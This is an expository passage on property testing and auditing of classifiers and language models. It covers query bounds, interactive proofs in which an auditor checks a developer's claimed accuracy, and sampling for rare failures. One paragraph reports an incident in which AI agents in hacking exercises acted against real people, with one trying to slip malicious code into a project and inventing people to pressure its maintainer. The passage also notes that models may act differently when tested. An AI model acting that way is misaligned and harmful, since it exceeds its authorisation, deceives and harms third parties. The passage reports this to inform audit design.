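| Functions of 3 out of 10,000 variables | at most 216 | at most 208 |
| Functions of 20 out of 10,000 variables | at least about 840,000 | fewer than 900 |
| Monotone functions of 1,000 bits | order 2^√n, about 3 billion without constants | 60,000 with the edge test; the best tester needs about √n, ignoring constants and logarithms |

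There are 2^1,000 linear functions of 1,000 bits, and each answer a learner gets is a single bit. With 999 answers, the learner can therefore identify a randomly chosen function with probability at most 1/2. Learning an approximate copy is no easier, because any two different linear functions disagree on half of all inputs.

For k-juntas, learning takes on the order of 2^k + k log n queries for constant ε, compared with k log k for testing. The learner can find the variables that matter with the tester's binary search, then query one input for each of the 2^k combinations of their values. With k = 3, this adds only eight queries to the test, so an auditor might as well learn the whole rule. With k = 20, there are about a million combinations. If the function's values are random, a learner who has seen fewer than 80% of them will guess about half of the rest wrong, for an error above 10%.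 *Quantum Algorithms for Learning and Testing Juntas* (2007) gives the corresponding lower bound of order 2^k + log n.

*Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) states that about 2^√n samples, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent, are enough to learn monotone functions under the uniform distribution. A learner can't do much better for small constant ε, because a monotone function can take an arbitrary value in each of the roughly 2^√n regions of the Talagrand construction. A learner has to visit most of these regions to find their values, but a tester only needs to know whether some pair of inputs violates monotonicity.

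### Learning the form without finding the variables

For the usual classes, a tester built from a proper learner always needs a number of queries that depends on n. Even if the class contains only the n functions that each copy one input bit, identifying the right one takes log₂ n yes-or-no answers. In *Testing for Concise Representations* (2007), Diakonikolas, Lee and colleagues avoided this dependence on n by learning the form of a function without identifying its variables.

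Their method works for classes in which every function is close to a junta in the same class. One example is the class of rules that approve anyone who meets all the conditions on at least one of ten lists. On uniform inputs, fewer than 1 in 1,000 applicants meet every condition on a list with ten or more conditions. Deleting all lists of that length changes at most 1% of decisions and leaves a rule that uses at most 90 facts, however many facts there are in total.

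Servedio (2010), in *Testing by implicit learning*, describes the tester in three steps:

1. *Find the blocks that matter.* Divide the variables into random blocks and find those that affect the output, as in the junta tester. Reject if there are too many. With enough blocks, each one found probably contains a single relevant variable.
2. *Build short examples.* Draw a random input z and query f(z). In each block found, separate the variables that are 1 in z from those that are 0. Then find out which of the two groups affects the output by giving each group fresh random values in other random inputs. If the group of ones does, the hidden relevant variable is 1 in z. Record one bit per block, together with f(z).
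3. *Look for a matching form.* Accept if some function in the class, written in terms of these few bits, fits all the examples.

For example, the tester may find that a lender approves applicants when the hidden facts in blocks 4 and 17 are both 1, without knowing that they are income and savings. If f is in the class, the nearby junta fits the examples with high probability. If f is far from the class and from every junta, the first step probably rejects it. If f is far from the class but close to a junta, then given enough random examples, probably no function in the class fits them, so the third step rejects.

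Up to logarithmic factors, this takes 1/ε² queries for decision lists and s⁴/ε² for rules with s lists or decision trees of size s. The third step makes no queries, but its running time is exponential in s. *Almost Optimal Testers for Concise Representations* (2019) reduced the number of queries for many of these classes and extended the results to distribution-free testing. *DNF formulas are efficiently testable with relative error* (2026) still relies on the method to handle rules that accept very few inputs, where ordinary distance is uninformative.

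In practice, making the number of queries independent of n helps little here, because log n is small. With 10,000 variables, a binary search identifies a relevant variable in about 14 queries, and the auditor can then read its value in every later example without further queries. Reading a variable that the auditor hasn't identified takes new queries for each example. If the rule requires two of three facts to be favourable, giving new values to the group containing one of those facts changes the decision only a quarter of the time, so reading one fact takes up to 16 queries on average. An auditor with an ordinary number of variables should usually identify the relevant ones.

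### When testing costs as much as learning

Most of these savings depend on choosing the queries or knowing the distribution of the inputs. When an auditor has only random samples from an unknown distribution, the simplest tester for weighted votes, also called halfspaces, accepts if some weighted vote fits the whole sample. If the inputs are in general position, some weighted vote fits any labels on n + 1 of them, so this tester needs at least n + 2 samples to reject anything.

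Allowing two-sided error can let a tester use fewer samples than learning, but for weighted votes it saves at most a constant factor. For functions that output 1 on at most k inputs, a tester with two-sided error needs only about k/log k samples, while learning needs about k. Blais, Ferreira Pinto and Harms (2020) proved in *VC Dimension and Distribution-Free Sample-Based Testing* that testing weighted votes of n variables takes at least about n/log n samples, which left room for a similar saving. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) ruled this out in *Distribution-Free Halfspace Testing with Samples*. Testing takes Θ((n + log(1/δ))/ε) samples, the same order as learning, and the simplest tester achieves this. For 1,000 variables and ε = 10%, that is on the order of 10,000 samples.

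The proof hides each label inside its input:

1. Choose a secret key of n random numbers. For each sample, draw n random signs (+1 or −1) and a random label, also +1 or −1.
2. Add up the key's numbers with those signs, round the total down, add the label, and append the result to the input in binary.

Suppose the key consists of 3.2 and 5.6 and both signs are +1, so the total is 8.8. The appended number is 9 if the label is +1 and 7 if it is −1. Subtracting 8.8 from the appended number gives 0.2 or −1.8, whose sign is the label. This difference is a weighted sum of the input's bits, so a weighted vote computes every label correctly.

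In the bad version, the appended number hides a second random sign, and the label is an unrelated coin flip. A tester with far fewer than n samples can't tell the versions apart, because a slightly different key would explain the same appended numbers. Finding that key means solving one equation per sample with n unknowns, so there are plenty of solutions. (Chen and colleagues found this construction with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, after correcting errors in the proofs it proposed.)

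Testing again needs little data if the auditor has more information or more access. According to Blais and colleagues, about √n samples are enough when the inputs are known to be Gaussian. If the auditor can also choose its queries, a constant number of queries is enough.

For juntas, testing from random samples is cheaper than learning the function but no cheaper than finding its variables. Beretta, Harms and Koch (2025), in *Feature Selection and Junta Testing are Statistically Equivalent*, proved that both tasks take on the order of

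(√(2^k · L) + L)/ε samples, where L is the logarithm of the number of possible sets of k variables.

The square root comes from coincidences, as in the uniformity test. Samples rule out a set of k variables only if two inputs agree on all k but have different labels, and such pairs start to appear after about √(2^k) samples. For k = 20, 10,000 variables in total and ε = 10%, the formula without its constant gives on the order of 100,000 samples, well below the million or so values in the function's table.

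### Auditing a classifier without copying it

Auditors often want only one number, such as the difference in approval rates between two groups. They could copy the classifier and measure the difference on the copy. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) estimates that this takes about d/ε² · log(1/δ) queries, where d is the VC dimension of the class. For weighted votes on 1,000 facts, with ε and δ both 5%, that is about 1.2 million queries, ignoring constant factors. The copy may also expose the owner's model.

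A copy that is accurate overall can still give a poor estimate of the difference between groups. *Active Fourier Auditor for Estimating Distributional Properties of ML Models* (Ajarra, Ghosh and Basu, 2024) shows that the error in this estimate is at most the copy's error rate divided by the smaller group's share of the population. If a copy gives the wrong result for 2% of applicants, and all of them belong to a group that makes up 5% of the population, it is wrong for 40% of that group, and the estimated difference can be off by 40 percentage points.

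Their auditor looks only for the classifier's large Fourier coefficients. It starts with all sets of variables, whose squared coefficients add up to 1, and splits them by whether they contain the first variable. It uses queries to estimate the sum of squared coefficients in each half, discards any half below a threshold, and splits the rest by the next variable. From the remaining coefficients, it calculates the difference between groups, the robustness (how often small random changes to the input change the decision), and a measure like robustness of whether similar people get the same decision.

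Ajarra and colleagues give a count of about 1/ε² · log(1/δ) queries for the difference between groups and about 1/ε for the other two measures. The second count can't hold for every classifier. Suppose a classifier's decision on each input was fixed by a separate flip of the same biased coin. Estimating its robustness then amounts to estimating the coin's bias, which takes on the order of 1/ε² queries.

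Plain sampling also avoids copying the classifier. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,476 random applicants from each group are enough to estimate the difference between the groups to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. For robustness, 738 pairs of original and changed inputs give the same accuracy. Neither number depends on the type of classifier or the number of facts.

In the experiments, the Fourier auditor estimated the difference between groups more accurately than random sampling in all nine combinations of dataset and model. In the combination with the smallest improvement, its error was 0.120, against 0.127 for random sampling. In the one with the largest, its error was 0.006, against 0.077. When estimating robustness from 1,000 samples in one setting, random sampling had an average error of 0.333, against 0.078 for the Fourier auditor. But an unbiased estimate from 1,000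 independent yes-or-no outcomes is typically off by less than 0.02. Random sampling's error therefore can't be due to too few samples, and the comparison is weak evidence that the Fourier method saves queries.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) addresses a narrower question, which is only whether a measure of unfairness is within a legal tolerance. Its method aims to stop querying once the answers support a reliable decision, which can save many queries when the classifier's unfairness is far from the limit.

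### When to test first

Suppose a test takes T queries, learning takes L, and a share p of objects pass the test. Testing first and learning only the objects that pass takes T + pL queries on average, so it saves queries if T is less than (1 − p)L. For linear functions of 1,000 bits, T is 33 and L is 1,029, including the final comparison on fresh inputs, so testing first saves queries if more than about 3% of the functions fail. For weighted votes with random samples from an unknown distribution, T and L are of the same order, so the auditor should normally learn the object without testing it first.

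In *Property Testing*, Ron (2008) recommends using tests to choose which class of functions to learn. A polynomial of degree 2 over 1,000 bits has 500,501 coefficients, so a short test can save a lot of work fitting the wrong kind of function. If an approximation that is right on 99% of inputs is good enough, the test should be tolerant, meaning that it also accepts functions close to the class.

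Learning at once is also better when the auditor has several questions about the same object, because the auditor can answer them from a good copy without further queries. A test doesn't produce a copy. After a function of 1,000 bits passes the 33-query linearity test, at least 2^967 linear functions still fit every answer. Self-correction can recover the right value at any input, but only while the auditor can still query the function. An auditor who expects to lose access and will need predictions later has to learn the function while queries are still possible.

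## Cutting the cost with an untrusted helper

So far, the checker has had to make every query itself. Often somebody else could do most of the work, such as a developer who wants an auditor to certify its model, but that party may lie. In an interactive proof of proximity, a verifier with few queries exchanges messages with a prover who may know the whole object. The exchange must meet two conditions:

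1. If the object has the property, some prover strategy makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3.
2. If the object is ε-far from the property, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/3, whatever the prover does.

The second condition must hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The prover's only disadvantage is that it can't predict the verifier's random choices.

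Funda Ergün, Ravi Kumar and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced such proofs in 2004. Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson developed them in *Interactive proofs of proximity* (2013) for checking computations that a user has delegated to an untrusted server. Their main construction, which Goldreich presents in *A digest of the work of Rothblum, Vadhan, and Wigderson (2013)* (2026), covers roughly every property that many processors working in parallel can decide very quickly. Membership in a linear code is one such property, although a tester without a helper must read more than 5% of the string for the code described earlier.

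### Checking a claimed rate

Suppose a developer claims that its chatbot answers 90% of questions correctly, and an expert needs ten minutes to grade one answer. By Hoeffding's inequality, an auditor working alone must grade 4,612 answers to estimate the rate to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. That takes about 770 hours.

Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, describe a simple way to leave most of the grading to the developer:

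1. The auditor sends the developer m random questions.
2. The developer returns a score for each answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. The auditor rejects if the mean of these scores is too far from the claimed rate.
4. The auditor picks a few of the items at random, scores them again, and rejects if any score differs from the developer's.

If only 86% of the sampled answers are right and the developer reports the true scores, their mean is 86%, well short of the claim. Each false score raises the mean by only 1/m, so to report a mean of 90%, the developer has to falsely mark at least 4% of the answers as right. Each item the auditor re-scores then has at least a 4% chance of exposing a false score.

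If the reported mean differs from the sample's true mean by more than s, then more than a fraction s of the scores are false. For s = 2%, re-scoring 150 items finds a false score with at least 95% probability and takes 25 hours of grading instead of 770.

But re-scoring protects only against false scores, and the sample may also be unrepresentative. With 95% confidence, the rate in a sample of 4,612 questions is within two points of the true rate. If the scoring and sampling errors go in the same direction, the reported mean can be four points off.

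For a pass-or-fail decision, the sampling error counts twice. As in tolerant testing, the auditor must accept claims within ε₁ of the true rate and reject those off by more than ε₂, a gap of g = ε₂ − ε₁. If the sampling error is at most t, the auditor has to accept reported means up to ε₁ + t from the claim, or an honest developer with an unlucky sample would fail. A lucky sample can bring a dishonest developer's mean another t closer to its claim, so it must make up only the remaining g − 2t with false scores.

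The table shows three ways to divide a gap of two percentage points. In each, an honest developer fails with probability at most 5%, and a false claim passes with probability at most 8%.

| Sampling error allowed, in points | Items the developer scores | Share of false scores to detect | Items the auditor re-scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 295,111 | 1.5% | 199 |
| 0.5 | 73,778 | 1% | 299 |
| 0.75 | 32,791 | 0.5% | 598 |

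An auditor working alone would need to score 18,445 items for the same gap. In the middle row, the auditor scores about a sixtieth of that number, but the developer scores four times as many. The limits in Couteau and colleagues' main protocol are looser and would require re-scoring 598 items instead of 299 for the same sample.

Many other audit measures are rates or combine a few rates. For example, the difference in approval rates between two groups depends on four rates, two for each group: the share of all applicants who belong to the group, and the share who belong to it and are approved. If a group is small, the auditor needs narrower margins of error on these rates.

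### Why neither party can do much less

Couteau and colleagues prove that the auditor must evaluate at least on the order of 1/g items, however many messages the parties exchange. Suppose a claim is true, and somebody then makes it false by changing a random fraction 1.5g of the items. The developer can answer as if nothing had changed. An auditor that looks at far fewer than 1/g items will probably see none of the changed ones, so it will accept the false claim as readily as the true one.

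Together, the two parties need on the order of 1/g² evaluations. If they needed fewer, an auditor could carry out both parts of the protocol alone by following the honest developer's instructions for the developer's part. This would be an unaided test, and every unaided test needs on the order of 1/g² evaluations.

An honest developer must also accept some risk that a true claim will be rejected. Couteau and colleagues show that, for rates well away from 0 and 1, a protocol that never rejects a true claim requires the parties together to evaluate a constant fraction of all possible items. If the claim is that there are no faults, the auditor needs no helper, since a fault-free sample of order 1/g items is enough.

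### Real data and generated data

The auditor can't let the developer choose the questions, because the developer could pick easy ones. If the questions have to come from real users, the auditor must collect all m of them, even though it scores only a few. Couteau and colleagues prove that a helper can't reduce this number below order 1/g² for rates well away from 0 and 1. A dishonest developer can always act as if its claim were true, so only the auditor's own samples can show that the claim is false. Help from a developer is therefore most useful when collecting questions takes much less work than grading answers.

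Using generated questions reduces the auditor's work. Suppose a public program turns any random string into a test question, and a short seed determines the whole list of strings. Both parties can then produce any question on the list, so the auditor only has to generate the ones it re-scores.

The developer doesn't need to send every score either. The auditor secretly chooses an item, and the developer reports the total for the sample and then the total for each half. They repeat the split on the half that contains the chosen item until only that item remains. The auditor checks at each step that the two halves add up, and re-scores the last item. If the first total is off by a share s of the items, this exposes the error with probability at least s, just as re-scoring an item from a full list would. *Distribution-Free Proofs of Proximity* (2023) introduced the method in its study of helpers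 for testers that must work under an unknown input distribution.

Many auditors can share one public sample, so the developer needs to run the model on it only once. The same sample can also serve several yes-or-no criteria if everyone fixes them in advance. For a gap of two points, checking 100 criteria takes about 166,000 questions, compared with about 74,000 for one. Each criterion that needs a new human judgement still adds grading work.

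However, the auditor learns only how the model performs on generated questions. If the generated and real data are at total variation distance τ, the overall rates can differ by up to τ. As with a copied classifier, the rates within small groups can differ by much more. Checking that the generated data resemble real data is a separate problem and may need many samples.

### What the auditor must secure first

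This assumes that the model stays the same once the developer has seen the sample. Otherwise the developer could correct the model's answers to the sampled questions and then report true scores, and re-scoring would find nothing wrong. The auditor should therefore secure a fixed copy of the model before anyone draws the sample, use that copy when re-scoring, and run a new audit for each new version of the model.

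Nobody with an interest in the result should be able to predict or influence the sample. If a developer could try 1,000 seeds and keep the most favourable one, a model with 90% accuracy would typically score about 91.4% on 4,612 questions, even if every answer were scored correctly. Couteau and colleagues suggest deriving the seed from a lottery draw held after the parties have fixed the model, the question generator, the scoring rules and the way to turn the draw into a seed.

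The auditor needs separate, private randomness to choose which items to re-score, and it must keep those choices secret until the developer has committed to its scores. A developer who knew the choices in advance could report those items truthfully and lie about the rest.

### When the two judges disagree

When people do the grading, even an honest developer's scores will sometimes differ from the auditor's. Rejecting at the first difference would fail almost everyone, so the auditor has to allow some mismatches.

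Suppose the developer's judge and the auditor's judge disagree on a share κ of the items. If the developer is honest, about a share κ of the re-scored items will be mismatches. The two judges' average scores differ by at most κ, so if the developer's claim is more than g away from its own judge's average, it is more than g − κ away from the auditor's. Leaving sampling error aside, more than a share g − κ of the items must then be mismatches. The auditor can distinguish this case from an honest claim only if g is greater than 2κ.

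Couteau and colleagues give the number of items to re-score as order g/(g − 2κ)². For g = 2% and κ = 0.5%, the auditor has to tell a mismatch rate of 0.5% from one of 1.5%. If it re-scores 1,050 items and rejects at ten or more mismatches, it has about a 5% chance of error in either direction. If the judges always agreed, 150 items would be enough.

Human judges often disagree much more than this. The two doctoral students who labelled SQL tasks in the earlier example agreed on 86% of them, so κ was 14%. With judges like these, the auditor could detect only claims that are off by more than 28 percentage points. Clearer grading instructions would help more than a larger sample.

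If the scores are ratings on a scale, the auditor can ignore small differences and count only larger ones as mismatches. In an example from Couteau and colleagues, two judges' ratings on a scale from 0 to 1 always differ by at most 0.1, and the gap is about 0.21. Ignoring differences of up to 0.1 then reduces the number of re-scored items about twentyfold.

The auditor has to know κ beforehand, for example from a trial in which both judges grade the same items. If it overestimates κ, it will accept false scores as ordinary disagreement. A similar problem arises in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which uses an interactive proof of proximity to check long computations that rely on outside judgements, a few of which may be wrong.

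### Claims about distributions

A helper can't do much to show that a source of random values is uniform. Alessandro Chiesa and Tom Gur proved in 2018 that the auditor still needs on the order of √N samples of its own, where N is the number of possible values. If the source is uniform, an honest helper knows nothing that the auditor doesn't, so the auditor can work out the helper's answers itself.

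Suppose the auditor does this for every source, with an imaginary helper that always answers as if the source were uniform. If the source is uniform, the auditor accepts with probability at least 2/3, as it would with a real helper. If the source is far from uniform, the imaginary helper is one of the dishonest helpers the protocol must withstand, so the auditor accepts with probability at most 1/3. The auditor therefore has an unaided uniformity test, and every such test needs order √N samples.

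A helper can be far more useful for showing that a source is not uniform. Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, give a protocol for this in which the number of samples doesn't depend on N:

1. The auditor secretly flips a coin. On heads it draws a value from the source, and on tails it picks a value uniformly at random.
2. The auditor sends the value to the helper, who guesses how the coin landed.
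3. After repeating this several times, the auditor accepts that the source is far from uniform if enough guesses were right.

The program that should choose among a million test cases uses only half of them. A helper who knows which half can guess "heads" when the case is in that half and "tails" otherwise. This guess is always right on heads and right half the time on tails, so it is right three quarters of the time overall. If the program were uniform, the case would contain no information about the coin, and any guess would be right half the time. With 42 rounds, the auditor can accept at 27 or more correct guesses and keep both error probabilities below 5%, while drawing from the program only about 21 times on average.

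If the source is at total variation distance D from uniform, the best possible guess is right with probability 1/2 + D/2. This also protects the auditor against claims about sources that are close to uniform but not exactly uniform. Without a helper, distinguishing sources close to uniform from those far from it takes on the order of N/log N samples.

The two tasks differ in what the honest helper contributes. To show that a source is far from uniform, the helper uses its knowledge of which values the source favours. The auditor lacks this knowledge, so it can't do the helper's job itself.

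Canonne and colleagues have in mind a seller who wants to convince a buyer that a dataset contains interesting patterns. They extend the protocol to two sellers who each know only their own data and want to show that their datasets differ. The buyer again needs only a constant number of samples, while comparing the datasets without help takes at least order N^(2/3).

The protocol also works with any other reference distribution that the auditor can sample from, including a language model's answers. Suppose someone claims that an endpoint serves a different model from the one it advertises. If they can compute how probable a text is under each model, and the two models' answers are far apart in total variation distance, they can prove the claim to an auditor who has a trusted copy of the advertised model. An honest provider can't use the same method to prove that it serves the right model,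 because it would have to show that the two distributions are close.

### Learned models and competing helpers

A helper can also train a model and then prove that the model is nearly as accurate as the best in some class. The auditor can't check this just by measuring the model's error, because it doesn't know how small an error is possible. Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff introduced this kind of proof, called PAC verification, in 2021. *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* (Ngo and Kim, 2026) describes one PAC verification protocol, for an auditor who has only random labelled examples and a learning algorithm that needs labels for inputs it chooses. The auditor asks the helper for those labels and mixes in some inputs whose labels it already knows. The helper can't tell which inputs these are, so if it gives many false labels,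 it will probably get some of the known ones wrong.

Ngo and Kim remove the need for a conversation when the learning algorithm uses the data only to estimate averages. The developer publishes the model along with every estimate the algorithm used. Each user can then check the estimates on data from their own setting and repeat the algorithm's calculations. About 16,100 samples are enough to check 10,000 published averages of yes-or-no values to within two percentage points with 95% confidence. The number of samples needed grows only as the logarithm of the number of estimates, because the developer fixed all the estimates before the user drew any data. If a learner instead chooses each question based on earlier answers, the number of samples it needs grows roughly as the square root of the number of estimates.

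*Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026) uses two competing helpers, at least one of them honest, to find the more accurate of two models. For example, the models may predict how proteins interact, and checking a prediction may take an expensive laboratory experiment. The auditor sends both helpers the same random inputs, and each reports the models' predictions and the true answers. If the reports agree, they must be correct, because at least one helper is honest. If they differ, the auditor checks a single disputed value and relies on the helper who was right about it. The auditor therefore needs at most one experiment, while the single-helper method the paper describes needs more known answers as the margin shrinks.

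With two competing helpers, the auditor can even compare models that disagree on very few inputs, which a random sample would miss. To sample only from those inputs, the auditor needs reliable counts of them. One helper states the total and the count for each half of all possible inputs. If the total is false, then either the two counts don't add up to it or at least one of them is also false. The other helper points to a half with a false count, and they repeat the process on that half until a single input is left for the auditor to check. With only one helper, the auditor has to choose halves at random and usually misses a small error, but a second helper who is honest always leads it to the false value.

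The helpers may have to examine every possible input, so this is practical only for small input spaces or models with a simple known structure. The auditor also has to make sure that the helpers are real rivals, because if both give the same false answers, there is no dispute to check.

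## Why random samples miss rare and concentrated failures

Without competing helpers, a checker will usually miss failures that affect only a few inputs. The definition of a tester allows this, because an object that fails on less than a fraction ε of inputs is ε-close to one that never fails.

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one request in a million. A sample of 10,000 random requests has about a 1% chance of containing one, but 100 million user requests will produce about 100. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in deployment. By the zero-failure limit, 10,000 clean tests rule out only rates above about 0.03%, which would still allow about 30,000 dangerous answers in 100 million. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million clean tests.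 If an expert needs ten minutes to grade each answer, the grading would take about 500,000 hours.

Measuring such a rate takes even more tests. The typical relative error of an estimate is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of failures found, so an error of 10% requires about 100 failures. If the failure probability is 10^−r, finding that many takes about 10^(r+2) tests, the figure given in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026). For a failure probability of one in a million, this is about 100 million tests.

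### The older argument about aircraft software

Engineers debated this problem for flight-control software long before language models. Aviation rules call for less than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli (1993) argued that no realistic amount of testing can show that software meets this standard. Being 95% sure would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

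Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Suppose a program has run for t hours without failing, we know nothing else about it, and we considered all failure rates equally plausible beforehand. Then the chance that it runs for another t hours without failing is only one half.

One reply is to build several versions of the program and use the majority output. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and do so independently, both fail in the same hour only once in 10 billion hours. But in a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Showing that two versions are independent enough takes as much testing as showing the original claim did.

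Another reply is that engineers usually know something about a program before testing it, for example from a mathematical proof about the code. Strigini and Andrey Povyakalo worked out in 2013 how much this helps. If we are 90% sure before testing that a program has no faults, and it then passes m tests, the probability of any failure in the next m uses is at most 2.6%, whatever the failure rate of a faulty version would be. This is far better than one half, but almost all of the confidence comes from the initial 90%. A proof may justify that figure for a program with a short specification, but the figure is much harder to justify for a language model, which nobody expects to be free of faults.

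### Rare, severe and concentrated

A failure is rare if it occurs in a small share of uses, and severe if each occurrence does a lot of harm. Failures are concentrated if most of them occur on a small share of the inputs. A rare failure may be harmless, and concentrated failures may be very common for the people they affect.

Suppose 0.1% of the questions a chatbot receives are about one medicine. The chatbot gets 10% of those wrong and makes no mistakes elsewhere, so its overall error rate is one in 10,000. A random sample of 1,000 questions misses the problem with probability 0.9999^1,000, or about 90%. A sample of 100 questions about the medicine misses it with probability 0.9^100, or about 0.003%. To have a 95% chance of finding an error, a tester needs about 30,000 random questions, compared with 29 about the medicine.

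A random sample is just as likely to miss evenly spread errors as concentrated ones if the overall error rate is the same. Concentration does matter to a patient who asks 20 questions about the affected medicine and has an 88% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. It also means that targeted questions may find the errors more easily than a random sample, if the medicine is among the topics chosen for testing. However, if the model can detect that it is being tested, its answers may look fine even on questions about the medicine.

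The overall error rate can also change while the model stays the same. If questions about the medicine grow from 0.1% to 1% of traffic, the overall error rate rises tenfold. This is especially dangerous when users look for failures on purpose. *SCARCE* (2026) therefore models the users of a language model as a large benign group and a small adversarial one whose size can be adjusted.

A small review can easily miss severe failures. For example, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a set of hacking exercises 122 times in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of those runs. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it.

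If a reviewer had read ten of the 122 runs, chosen at random, the chance of missing all ten bad ones would have been

(112/122) × (111/121) × … × (103/113) ≈ 41%.

Reducing the chance of missing every bad run to 5% takes a random sample of 31 runs. A sample of ten from the 122 runs had only an 8% chance of including the one with the malicious code. Sampling only from the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5 would have helped, because they included nine of the bad runs. Ten random runs from those 43 would miss all nine about 7% of the time. But the reviewer would have needed a reason to suspect that model.

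AISI discovered the incident when its security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then checked all 122 runs with automated scanning and expert review. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, they also scanned about 40,000 older transcripts.

Ten in 122 doesn't estimate how often the models would do this in ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking and allowed internet access. Some agents also used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs weren't independent. Still, the behaviour was not a one-off. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked, even in situations where it said, when asked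 directly, that attacking would harm real people. Because the investigators knew which situation to recreate, they didn't have to wait for a rare event.

### Sampling where failures are likely

Stratified sampling divides the inputs into groups, samples each group separately, and weights each group's failure rate by its share of the traffic. With 1,000 tests, the chatbot's auditor could use 500 on the medicine and 500 on everything else. About 50 of the 500 medicine tests would fail. The medicine accounts for 0.1% of the traffic, so its 10% failure rate contributes 0.01% to the overall rate.

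The 500 clean tests outside the group rule out only failure rates above about 0.6% there, which is 60 times the rate the auditor has just found. A thousand tests on random traffic would have given a limit of 0.3%. The auditor has therefore learned a great deal about one medicine, but slightly less about everything else than a fully random sample would have shown.

If the auditor has rough failure rates for each group, it can divide the tests more efficiently. Neyman allocation gives each group tests in proportion to its share of traffic times the standard deviation of its results. If requests outside the group fail once in a million times, this puts 23% of the tests on the medicine and reaches a given accuracy with about a sixtieth of the tests that uniform sampling needs. The auditor doesn't know these rates in advance, so in practice they have to come from a pilot sample. *Prioritizing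 Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) covers the related choice of which prompts to run many more times when many prompts have each given a few clean answers. Its method bases that choice on the early results and similarities between prompts.

Importance sampling works without separate groups. The checker draws inputs from a distribution q that favours likely failures, then corrects for having done so. If p is the normal distribution of inputs,

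failure rate under p = the average, over x drawn from q, of p(x)/q(x) if x fails and 0 otherwise.

Suppose q takes half of its inputs from normal traffic and half from questions about the medicine. Each question about the medicine is then about 500 times as likely as usual, so a failure on one gets a weight of about 1/500, while a failure on any other input gets a weight of 2. With 1,000 tests, the estimate is typically within 14% of the true rate. Uniform sampling would need about 530,000 tests to be as accurate.

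Now suppose there is a second problem that nobody has thought of. The chatbot gets every Welsh request wrong, and one request in 10,000 is in Welsh. The true error rate is then 0.02%. About 95% of the time, the 1,000 tests contain no Welsh request, and the estimate comes out near 0.01%, half the true rate. If they do contain one, it adds 0.2 percentage points, making the estimate about ten times too high. The method is still right on average, but the auditor runs it only once. When the tests contain no Welsh request, the estimate's calculated error is only about 14%, so the auditor has no sign that half of the failures are missing.

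*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls it under-coverage when a sampling distribution undersamples one kind of failure that matters under normal traffic. Such a distribution can produce many failures and still give a bad estimate.

The ideal q would draw each input in proportion to its normal probability times its probability of failing, but this again requires the checker to know already where the failures are. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) approaches this ideal by repeatedly sampling from the current q and shifting q towards the failures found. It also mixes in some of the original distribution, which keeps the weights from growing without limit. In the example above, the half taken from normal traffic limits the weights, and without it the Welsh requests would never appear.

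Another method estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. Suppose a harmful answer has to pass through five recognisable stages, and one answer in ten gets from each stage to the next, so the probability of a harmful answer is one in 100,000. The checker starts 1,000 answers and keeps the roughly 100 that reach the first stage. It continues each of these in ten different ways, gives each copy a tenth of the weight, and repeats the process at every stage. If the copies behave independently, about 5,000 partial answers estimate the probability with a typical error of about 20%. Uniform sampling would need over two million complete answers for the same accuracy.

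*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to text. The method regularly moves the sampling budget to unfinished answers that seem closer to the target event, judging by the model's internal representations. It therefore doesn't help with failures that show no sign in those representations until the last word.

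### Measuring distance against the positive inputs

Ordinary distance can also hide large differences between functions that rarely output 1. Suppose one fraud detector flags 1,000 of a billion possible transactions, and another flags 500 of those and 500 others. They disagree on one transaction in a million, even though they share only half their flags.

Chen, De and colleagues (2024), in *Relative-error monotonicity testing*, therefore measure the disagreement against the number of positive inputs, meaning those on which f outputs 1:

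relative distance from f to g = (number of inputs where f and g differ) / (number of inputs where f outputs 1).

The relative distance between the two fraud detectors is 1,000/1,000, or 100%. An ordinary tester can test for relative distance if we lower its threshold from ε to pε, where p is the share of positive inputs. But for a detector that flags one transaction in a million, the new threshold is a million times smaller.

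A relative-error tester avoids most of this work because it can draw random positive inputs, those on which the function outputs 1, as well as make queries. To test whether a function is monotone, it draws a random positive input, changes one of its zeros to a one, and rejects if the output falls to 0. Suppose a lender's classifier describes each applicant with 50 bits and approves about a million (2^20) of the 2^50 possible applicants. If the classifier is monotone, changing any of an approved applicant's zeros to ones must give another approved applicant. An approved applicant with z zeros therefore implies at least 2^z approvals, so z can be at most 20.

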